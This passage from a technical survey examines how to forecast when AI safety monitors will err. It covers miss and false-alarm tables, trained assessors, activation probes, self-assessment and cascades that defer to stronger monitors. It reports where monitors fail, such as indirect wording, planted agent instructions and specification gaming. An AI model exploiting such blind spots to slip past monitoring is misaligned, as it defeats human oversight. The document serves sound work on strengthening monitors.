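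The simplest assessor is a table of error rates for different kinds of input. Such a table can be useful because monitors do much better on some kinds than on others. AutoMonitor-Bench tested 22 monitors on 1,172 samples concerning safety and permission violations, 962 concerning sycophancy and bias, and 876 concerning specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task. Yang and colleagues found that monitors missed safety violations least often. They often missed sycophancy but raised few false alarms about it. Results for specification gaming fell in between and varied widely across monitors.

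A table therefore needs separate columns for misses and false alarms, and categories that a forecaster can recognise before knowing whether the item is harmful. AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each misbehaving response with a benign response to the same task, so a forecaster may be able to tell from the task which kind of misbehaviour to worry about, but not whether it happened.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives figures for only one monitor, Llama Guard 3, which missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that AI agents read. The false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. The paper attributes the difference in miss rates to Llama Guard's categories of harmful content, which only partly cover violations of an agent's policy.

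A forecaster that used only the kind of harmful item, as listed in this table, would separate Llama Guard's misses from its catches with an AUROC of about 0.68 on a set with equal numbers of the two kinds. But it would give every planted instruction the same forecast. Predicting which of those the guard will miss requires features that vary within a category, such as wording. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that monitors flag the same harmful request more often when its wording is more explicit, so indirect wording predicts misses.

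After developers change a monitor, an old table of its miss rates can mislead operators about where it will fail. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect safety violations in code. Its miss rate on those violations fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. Training on the full set of 153,581 examples still left the miss rate on specification gaming at 70%, up from 49% before any fine-tuning.

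Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for each problem they flagged, the monitors missed noticeably fewer safety violations, but false alarms in that category rose sharply. The same prompt helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because its signs are spread across a response rather than confined to one passage.

### How well trained assessors do: PredictaBoard

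This evidence comes from safety monitors, but it gives only average rates for kinds of input. The main tests that score forecasts item by item come from question answering, where the system is a language model and success means giving the correct answer. The results in this part and the next come from such tests, so they show what assessors can do but not how well they would forecast a monitor's verdicts. At least one attempt has been made with safety monitors. SafeRoute is a system that chooses between a small and a large guard, but the version that relied on a separate text encoder failed.

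For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions across many subjects. They turned the questions into numbers in four ways, from counts of word sequences to OpenAI embeddings. For each language model and each of these four representations, they trained two forms of logistic regression and one classifier based on decision trees as assessors. That made 12 assessors per language model, or 492 model-assessor pairs. The assessors saw only the questions, not the models' answers or activations.

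Most of the assessors did little better than guessing, and some did worse. Only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues also used Winkler's score, a rescaled Brier score that is 0 for a forecaster that always predicts the model's overall accuracy and 1 for a perfect one. The best assessors scored about 0.15. No way of representing the questions was consistently best, and the method based on decision trees had the most calibration problems. Small language models fine-tuned as assessors did worse than these simpler methods.

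What this means in practice depends on how many errors an operator can accept. The benchmark's main measure is the predictably valid region, the largest share of questions that the operator can accept while keeping the error rate among them within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{PVR}(\varepsilon)=\max_\tau\{\text{coverage}(\tau):\text{selective risk}(\tau)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The region was fairly large for the best pairs when the limit was 20%. This was expected, because the most accurate model was right on 75% of questions, so only a few of its errors had to be excluded to meet the limit. The region shrank drastically at limits of 10% and 5%, and was close to zero for every assessor at stricter limits. The best pair at one limit was often not the best at another.

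A calculation shows why the drop is so steep. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, an assessor has an AUROC of 0.7, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Share of questions accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 3% |

Safety monitors may start from a lower error rate, but for a monitor that errs on 5% of inputs, this assessor would still have to set aside nearly half of the inputs to halve the error rate.

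Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro on unfamiliar material from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 problems that mostly test reasoning. The predictably valid regions were smaller, and calibration worsened most. The best pairs also changed. Part of that change was unavoidable, because the three versions of GPT-4o had no results on BIG-Bench Hard, and one of them belonged to the best MMLU-Pro pair at the 20% limit. Still, an operator can't assume that the assessor that does best on familiar inputs will do best on new ones.

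In that best pair, the assessor was most wrongly confident of success on short questions that often looked straightforward. It wrongly expected failure on very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. For instance, it gave GPT-4o only a 35% chance on a long legal question about carrying cash into Canada, which GPT-4o answered correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard these forecasts as reasonable and attribute the errors to unexpected behavior by the language model. But the assessor may have relied heavily on length and subject, which are weak evidence of whether a particular short question contains a trap. A monitor's assessor could likewise be too confident that the monitor will judge a short, innocent-looking message correctly.

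The assessors had very little to learn from some models. The richest embeddings produced the best Winkler's scores for the most accurate models. For the least accurate models, they produced worse scores than simple word counts, which suggests that the assessors were overfitting to noise in the training data.

In an online forecasting challenge cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, people only marginally beat guessing at predicting GPT-4's performance, so they are not an easy substitute for a trained assessor. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The study disabled or omitted hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise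 use it to solve the task before giving its forecast.

### Rating what an input demands

PredictaBoard's language models date from 2024 or earlier, and its assessors were basic. A later approach did better by changing how it described the inputs. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, from 0 to "5 or above". The rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, as well as knowledge of various fields. They also cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier with multiple choice.

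Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. In practice, Zhou and colleagues gave all 19 numbers to a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) and trained it on each model's record of success and failure.

They compared this assessor with two others: a random forest that used averaged word embeddings, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The data covered 15 language models and 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives AUROC and then calibration error, averaged over the language models with more weight on the accurate ones.

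| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.04 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were better calibrated than the fine-tuned model but ranked questions no better. They did rank questions better on new material. The embedding-based assessor did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of only 0.40 for GPT-4o. It had probably learned to recognise each benchmark and recall how well the model being tested did on it, which doesn't help with a new benchmark.

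This may also explain why even word embeddings scored 0.81 here, while PredictaBoard's best assessors reached only about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues mixed many easy and hard tasks together, so an assessor could score well by telling the tasks apart. PredictaBoard's questions all came from one benchmark. Likewise, if a safety monitor's assessor were tested on a mix of obvious insults and disguised attacks, a high AUROC might mean only that it could tell the two apart. Testing it within each kind of input would show whether it could also predict the monitor's reliability on similar inputs.

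OpenAI's o1, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, was more accurate than GPT-4o but harder to predict. The demand-based assessor's AUROC was lower for o1 on familiar tasks (0.85 against 0.88) and much lower on new benchmarks (0.71 against 0.83). Zhou and colleagues suggest that their data contained too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. They expect that training questions covering more combinations of demands would make forecasts on new benchmarks closer in quality to those on familiar tasks, but they haven't tested this.

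The random forest trains in about four seconds, compared with 300 hours on one graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama, but a language model first has to rate the demands of every question using 18 rubrics. For a lightweight monitor, those ratings could easily take more compute than running the monitor. An operator could use fewer rubrics, since Zhou and colleagues found that the six most informative scales gave comparable predictions.

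The approach has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's summary of the published work, *ADeLe*, reports that the approach predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Accuracy is a different measure from AUROC. A forecaster that always predicted success would have been 71% accurate for GPT-4o in the 2025 study, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly.

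Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe their work as purely about capabilities in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, and call safety demands a promising future direction. Some of the 18 existing scales might suit monitors, such as those for specialist knowledge and for understanding what a writer wants, since judging a message can require either. Other parts would not transfer, such as how easily a model can guess the answer. This matters a good deal when some questions are multiple choice and others are open, but a monitor always chooses between the same two verdicts.

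Another limit of demand ratings is that they measure only how hard a task is, while monitors often fail because they favor one verdict. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, flagged most of the harmless items in Hu's tests, and many of those were probably not hard to judge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures such tendencies, which it calls propensities, and compares assessors that use only rated demands with assessors that also use propensities. For a monitor, the relevant propensity would be how readily it flags inputs.

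### What the assessor learns to predict

A record of 1s and 0s leaves out how wrong a verdict was. Let $r$ be the probability that a monitor gave to the correct verdict. If it passes a harmful message with $r=0.49$, it was nearly undecided; if it does so with $r=0.01$, it was confidently wrong. A simple record counts both as one miss. If the monitor reports probabilities, the assessor can learn to predict a score based on $r$ instead. Two standard choices are the logarithmic and quadratic scores:

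$$S_L=\ln r\qquad\qquad S_Q=1-2(1-r)^2.$$

When $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the logarithmic score drops by 1.6 and the quadratic score by 1.1. When $r$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithmic score drops by another 2.3 but the quadratic score by only 0.3. In training, the logarithmic score therefore penalizes an assessor more for failing to learn which inputs cause confident errors.

An assessor can predict the score an operator cares about better if it is trained on a different score. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, tested this on ten classification problems, including credit-card fraud and bank marketing. They trained up to 255 versions of standard classifiers on each problem, recorded their scores, and then trained assessors to predict those scores. Assessors trained on the logarithmic score, with their predictions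 converted afterwards, were compared with assessors trained directly on the target score. The converted predictions ranked the items more accurately in 8 of the 10 problems when the target was the quadratic score, and in 9 of 10 when it was the spherical score.

These problems all used tabular data, and none involved language models or safety monitors. The advantage may also depend on how a system's errors are distributed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues think the logarithmic score helps when confident errors are rare, because it gives those errors more weight. They expect it to work less well when a classifier's probabilities cluster around one half.

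In their experiments with numerical predictions, such as house prices, training an assessor to predict an error's direction as well as its size usually made its forecasts of the size worse, which may be a warning for monitors. Assessors trained on the signed squared error forecast its size less accurately than those trained directly on the size in nine of ten problems, and tied in the other. The assessors trained on signed errors tended to predict values near zero and so underestimated the errors.

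An operator could make the same mistake by recording misses as −1, false alarms as +1 and correct verdicts as 0. An input equally likely to cause a miss or a false alarm would then average zero, the same as an input the monitor always gets right. Training one assessor for misses and another for false alarms avoids this. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest something similar for any measure made up of several parts.

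Separate forecasts also let the operator take costs into account. If a miss is $m$ times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss from following the monitor is

$$m\,P(\text{miss}\mid x)+P(\text{false alarm}\mid x).$$

With $m=10$, the earlier record of 8 misses and 36 false alarms in 100 questions about medicine doses gives an expected loss of 1.16 per question. Another kind of question might produce 2 misses and 42 false alarms in 100, for an expected loss of 0.62, little more than half as much. An assessor trained only on whether the monitor was right would give both kinds the same forecast, a 0.56 probability that the monitor is right.

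### Query performance prediction

Search engine researchers have worked on a similar problem, called query performance prediction, for more than twenty years. They try to tell which queries return useful documents without asking anyone to judge the results. The field distinguishes forecasts made before the search from those made after it, much like the pre-run and post-run forecasts for monitors.

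A simple forecast before the search looks at how rare the words in the query are. If $n_t$ of the $N$ documents in a collection contain the word $t$, its inverse document frequency is

$$\text{idf}(t)=\ln\frac{N}{n_t}.$$

In a collection of a million documents, a word found in a thousand of them scores 6.9, and a word found in half of them scores 0.7. A query of common words is often vague, so a low average score across its words predicts poor results.

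A well-known forecast made after the search is the clarity score, which Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft introduced in *Predicting Query Performance* (2002). It compares the words in the documents that the search brings back with the words in the whole collection:

$$\text{clarity}(q)=\sum_w P(w\mid q)\,\log_2\frac{P(w\mid q)}{P(w)}.$$

$P(w\mid q)$ is the frequency of the word $w$ in a model of the retrieved documents' language, and $P(w)$ is its frequency in the whole collection. If the results concentrate on one topic, their vocabulary is distinctive and the score is high. If they mix unrelated documents, their vocabulary resembles that of the collection and the score is close to zero.

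Forecasts made after the search have generally been more accurate because they can use what the search found, but they require running the search first. Researchers can measure the difference by making both kinds of forecast for the same queries and checking how closely each matches the actual quality of the results. The equivalent test for a monitor would compare how well an assessor and the monitor's own confidence predict the monitor's errors on the same inputs, scoring misses separately.

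Unlike a trained assessor, a forecast based on word rarity doesn't use a search engine's past failures, so it is the same for a given query whichever engine handles it. A similar method for safety monitors would predict that WildGuard and ShieldGemma fail on the same messages, even though ShieldGemma's policy leaves out whole types of harm.

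## Forecasts from a model's activations before it answers

An assessor that works from the text alone cannot see how the monitor processes it. When the monitor is a language model, an operator can record some of that processing before the monitor gives a verdict. The model reads the whole prompt in one pass, then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At the end of the reading pass, each layer of the network holds a list of often several thousand numbers for the last token of the prompt. A probe can use one of these lists to predict whether the answer will be right.

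The evidence comes from models that answer questions, write code or control a robot, not from safety monitors, so applying it to monitors is an inference.

### Fitting the probe

An engineer can build a probe for a chat filter in the same way as an assessor, but saves the filter's activations at the last token of each prompt and uses them in the logistic regression in place of word counts:

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot h_\ell(x))}}.$$

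Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, usually rescaled so that each number has the same average and spread across the training messages. Training the probe leaves the filter itself unchanged. (A probe can also serve as a monitor, but then it predicts harm, not whether a monitor will be right.)

The engineer also has to choose which layer and token the probe reads. Prompts to chat models end with a few formatting tokens that introduce the reply. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried each of these tokens at every layer and kept the combination that did best on validation data. This kind of search can make a probe look better than it is. In one of their tests, on school-level maths problems, the chosen combination had an AUROC of 0.921 on the validation data but only 0.629 on the test set.

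### Ruling out simpler explanations

Activations also reflect simple features of the prompt, such as its length. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that language models tend to do worse on longer maths problems, so a probe that picked up only length could still beat guessing. An engineer can check for this by training one forecaster on prompt length alone and another on word counts, and the probe is worth having only if it beats both.

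Another check is to remove the effect of length from the activations. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, fits a straight line that predicts each activation $h_j$ from the number of tokens $L$ in the prompt, and keeps only what the line doesn't explain:

$$h_j'=h_j-(\alpha_j+\beta_j L).$$

A probe trained on $h'$ can't use any straight-line relationship between length and the activations, though it could still use a curved one.

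A probe may also learn to recognise the kind of question. Models usually fail on questions about events after their training data ends, and those questions often mention a recent year, so a probe could do well just by detecting the year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) addressed this by adding questions about obscure older facts. On this set, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B was at most 3 percentage points more accurate at predicting right answers than the best forecaster without access to activations, which is within the noise.

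On two public sets of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 21 to 25 points, several times as much as Qwen's on one set and about twice as much on the other. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model did about the same as the small one. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, and found no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen. If training matters this much, an operator can't assume a probe that works on one monitor will work on another.

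### Factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used an even simpler probe than logistic regression. Let $\mu_1$ be the average activations for questions that the model answered correctly, and $\mu_0$ the average for the others. The probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie in the direction from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$:

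$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_0+\mu_1).$$

The score ranks questions but isn't a probability. The researchers trained the probe on general trivia questions, then tested it on five other sets without refitting it. They compared it with an assessor trained on embeddings of the same trivia questions, and with each model's own stated confidence. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

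| Test set | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor did slightly better on trivia, but the probe held up better on almost all the new material. This suggests that the activations carry some information about what the particular model can answer, beyond the topic of the question. Neither method worked well on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic success may correspond to different directions in the activations. However, the trivia probe did well on simple sums, so the difficulty may be with problems that take several steps.

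Some of the probe's success may come from predicting refusals. A few models answered "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as errors, and those questions had some of the lowest scores. A probe on a monitor that can only answer "safe" or "harmful" wouldn't have this clue. In Kazei's tests of Llama, though, about 83% of the gain from activations remained after removing refusals from the evaluation.

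The probe gave stable results with only 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 were enough to match its results with the full training set of about 48,500. But the models got many of those questions wrong, while monitors rarely miss, so a probe that predicts a monitor's misses would need far more labelled messages, as an assessor would.

### Mathematics and code

Probes do better on word problems when trained on mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict whether the most common of five sampled answers would be right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.784, compared with 0.568 for word counts and 0.59 for length. On MATH, a harder set with 5,000 test problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.845, compared with 0.761 for word counts and 0.68 for length. Probes trained on MATH scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on GSM8K for six of the seven models and settings tested, but only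 0.515 for the seventh, a DeepSeek reasoning model.

These probes also predicted how hard problems are for people, and did so better than they predicted how hard problems are for the model. On contest problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, the rank correlation between a probe's predictions and those ratings was 0.83 to 0.87. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's success rate on the same problems, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. A monitor's probe might likewise be better at finding messages that anyone would struggle to judge than messages that the monitor in particular misjudges.

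Di Cicco's study of code used 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and one model, Qwen3-4B, which solved 40% of them at the first attempt. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test tasks. The AUROC was 0.842 with the effect of prompt length removed, and prompt length alone gave 0.657.

However, length is a weak baseline here. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word counts did nearly as well as activations on the same benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe scored 0.90 and word counts scored 0.84. For the DeepSeek model, word counts scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Di Cicco didn't compare the probe with word counts, so much of the 0.881 may come from information that an ordinary assessor could get from the text.

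### When the model reasons for longer

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from its activations, which is the most worrying result for monitors. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. From the low to the high setting, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe (a small neural network) recovered part of the loss, scoring 0.76 at the high setting.

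But the success rates are for MATH alone, while the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 (a set of 30 contest problems). The results for the individual datasets look quite different. The last row shows AMC, a larger set of contest problems that is not part of the average.

| Test set | Problems | Success, low | Success, high | Linear probe, low | Linear probe, high | Nonlinear probe, high |
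|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% | 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% | 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% | 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% | 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

On MATH, the linear probe didn't get worse. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model failed only two problems at the high setting, so the AUROC depends on where the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The nonlinear probe's recovery also comes only from AIME. On MATH and GSM8K, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one.

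AMC gives better evidence of a real decline, with AUROC falling from 0.793 to 0.691 on nearly 3,000 problems. The AUROC for word counts also fell, from 0.692 to 0.625. So the failures that remained after longer reasoning were harder to predict in general, and the decline isn't due only to how the model represents them.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes on activations from just before the reasoning began to predict five small models' answers to yes-or-no questions. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for judging whether someone's social behaviour was acceptable, the task most like a monitor's, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. The probes predicted the models' answers, not whether those answers were correct. Extending these results to monitors that reason before judging is an inference,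 but how well their verdicts can be predicted this way probably depends on whether the reasoning changes them.

If a monitor's reasoning mostly justifies a verdict that its activations determined before the reasoning began, longer reasoning shouldn't make its errors much harder to forecast. But a monitor may need the reasoning to decode a disguised message or work out what an agent's commands would do. Some of its errors would then arise during the reasoning, where a probe on the prompt can't detect them. Longer reasoning could make such a monitor more accurate but its errors harder to predict. Operators should therefore refit and retest the probe for each reasoning setting they use.

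Operators could also let the monitor start reasoning and read its activations a little later. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe applied after the first step had an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the figure for the full reasoning. For DS-R1-7B, a model trained to reason at length, the AUROC was 0.686. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), however, activations early in the reasoning added little to a forecast that already accounted for each question's difficulty. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, but an operator deciding which inputs need review has to compare different inputs.

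### A high AUROC with constant warnings

Even a probe with an excellent AUROC can be useless in practice. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In simulation, covering part of the camera image reduced its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. They trained a probe to read the model's activations at every step and warn shortly before a failure, so it makes its forecasts during a run rather than before it.

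Within failed runs, the probe separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A method based on how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496. Mahato and Ren set a warning threshold using runs with unaltered images. On those same runs, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, although warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps. Runs therefore lasted at least 126 steps on average, so a low rate of warnings per step still adds up to several interruptions per run.

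Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images. The AUROC is also probably too high, because the test runs had the same tasks and starting positions as the training runs, and the probe might partly have learned how far a run had progressed. The probe's AUROC was 0.689 on failed runs in which the image was shifted instead of partly covered.

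A monitor's forecaster has a similar problem because misses are rare. Suppose its AUROC for misses is 0.972, and its scores for misses and for other messages follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 90% of the misses, it also has to set aside about 8% of the other messages. If there are 10 misses per 1,000 messages, it sets aside eight or nine other messages for each miss it catches. If there is one miss per 1,000, it sets aside about 86.

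### Asking the model

A simpler approach is to ask a model how likely it is to succeed. On factual questions, this usually worked much worse than a probe, although on simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence was a better predictor (0.913) than its probe (0.835).

Asking models about effort or ability may predict failure better than asking about confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate seven aspects of their own performance, including confidence, ability and the effort required, on 38 tasks. Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence, and effort ratings were less overoptimistic. Using the best single rating for each model raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, but choosing that rating required knowing the results. The models gave most of these ratings after answering, but Bhattacharyya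 and colleagues report that asking about effort and ability beforehand also gave more reliable signals for deciding when to abstain.

Training helps much more. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding decisions that matched the model's record over five earlier attempts. The table gives macro-F1 on mathematics, a score out of 1 that averages how well a forecaster identifies the problems a model can solve and those it can't.

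| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Probe on the question | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Asking the trained model | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Part of the trained models' score came from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. When Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues randomly shuffled the decisions within each benchmark, macro-F1 fell by only 3 to 10 points. But the decisions also reflected each model's own abilities, since on coding problems they were more closely related to the model's own success rate than to an unrelated model's.

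A trained monitor would still have to write its self-assessment, which took about 151 tokens per problem for Qwen3-4B. It would use fewer tokens if it stated its decision first and stopped there, an approach that performed similarly. Training can also damage the ability the model is supposed to assess. Reinforcement learning left accuracy on mathematics almost unchanged, but models trained to copy the correct decisions kept only about a third of their accuracy on average. A probe avoids this risk because it doesn't alter the monitor.

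### What the forecast costs

A probe on the monitor's own activations can run only after the monitor has read the input, so it can save only the cost of writing the output. The probe itself takes very little computation, so the savings depend on how long the input is and how much the monitor writes. The table shows costs for a million inputs at the prices Lugoloobi and colleagues list for GPT-OSS-20B, which are $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written.

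| Task | Reading | Writing | Saved by stopping after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token message, one-token verdict | $70 | $0.30 | 0.4% |
| 1,000-token message, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $70 | $300 | 81% |
| 20,000-token agent log, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $1,400 | $300 | 18% |

Probing a monitor's activations before it answers saves almost no computation if the monitor gives a one-word verdict. Once the probe has its activations, the monitor needs only one more small calculation to produce its verdict and confidence score, so the operator might as well have both. The approach makes most sense for monitors that reason at length about short inputs.

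If a probe uses the chatbot's activations, reading the message takes no extra computation, because the chatbot has to read it anyway. The forecast would also be made before any part of the monitor runs. But the probe would have to predict the monitor's errors from another model's activations, whereas the probes described here all predicted the success of the model whose activations they used.

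## Deciding which inputs need a stronger monitor

An operator with two monitors can run the weaker one, which takes less compute, on every input and the stronger one only where it is likely to help. Engineers call this a cascade. The operator decides whether to call the stronger monitor after the weaker one has finished, so the weaker monitor's activations and score are available. At that point, a forecast about the weaker monitor is post-run, while a forecast about the stronger one is still pre-run. Much of the direct evidence on forecasting safety monitors comes from cascades.

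If a weaker monitor uses $k_1$ compute per input and passes a share $f$ of inputs to a stronger one that uses $k_2$, the average compute per input is $k_1+f k_2$. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues apply this formula to a probe on a chatbot's activations, followed by a classifier as large as the chatbot. They estimate that the probe uses roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's compute. Passing only 5% of inputs to the classifier, instead of all of them, would then reduce monitoring compute from 100% of the chatbot's to 5.1%.

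### The rule for deferring

Let $p_1(x)$ be the chance that the weaker monitor is right on input $x$, and $p_2(x)$ the chance that the stronger one is. Suppose that an error costs 1 and a call to the stronger monitor costs $c$. Keeping the weaker verdict has an expected cost of $1-p_1(x)$, and deferring has an expected cost of $1-p_2(x)+c$. Deferring is cheaper when

$$p_2(x)-p_1(x)>c.$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule has a lower expected cost. The table applies the rule to invented figures, with $c=0.05$.

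| Kind of message | Weaker monitor right | Stronger monitor right | Gain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | Keep |
| Coded slang | 70% | 92% | 22 points | Defer |
| Sarcasm that even human reviewers dispute | 55% | 56% | 1 point | Keep |
| A dialect that only the weaker monitor's training covered | 80% | 65% | −15 points | Keep |

An operator who deferred the inputs with the lowest $p_1$ would start with the sarcasm, where deferring almost never helps. If the operator can defer only a fixed share of inputs, the best choice is those with the largest gains, and $c$ becomes the smallest gain among the deferred inputs.

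Chow's rule for human review is the special case in which the stronger monitor is equally reliable on every input. Then $p_2$ is constant, and the operator can defer whenever $p_1$ falls below a threshold.

When a miss costs $m$ times as much as a false alarm, the calculation depends on the weaker verdict. Suppose the weaker monitor says "safe" and the input has a chance $h$ of being harmful. The stronger monitor would catch it with probability $q$ if it is harmful, and would wrongly flag it with probability $u$ if it is harmless. Deferring is worthwhile when

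$$m\,h\,q-(1-h)\,u>c.$$

With $m=10$, $h=0.02$, $q=0.8$ and $u=0.05$, the left side is 0.111. At a cost of 0.05, the operator should call the stronger monitor, even though the "safe" verdict has a 98% chance of being right. If the input uses a disguise that also fools the stronger monitor most of the time, so that $q=0.2$, the weaker monitor's confidence is the same but the left side is −0.009, and the call does more harm than good.

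### Training the monitors together or separately

Learning to defer is the research field that studies this problem. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes it as a generalization of abstention in which a classifier can pass an input to one or more experts who differ in ability and cost. An expert can be a person or a model.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the classifier and the deferral rule together. For a monitor, their method would add a third answer, "defer", to "harmful" and "safe". The network gives the three answers probabilities that add up to 1. Let $q_y$ be the probability of the correct label, $q_d$ the probability of "defer", and $e$ equal 1 if the expert was right on that training example and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

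$$-\ln q_y-e\ln q_d.$$

When the expert was wrong, only the correct label earns credit. When the expert was right, deferring earns credit too. The probabilities that minimise the average loss are

$$q_{\text{harmful}}=\frac{h}{1+p_2},\qquad q_{\text{safe}}=\frac{1-h}{1+p_2},\qquad q_d=\frac{p_2}{1+p_2},$$

so "defer" gets the highest probability exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the better of the two labels. If $h=0.7$ and $p_2=0.9$, the three probabilities are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, and the network defers. This is the rule above with $c=0$. The network computes its own verdict and the deferral score in the same pass, so what it forecasts before the run is the expert's reliability.

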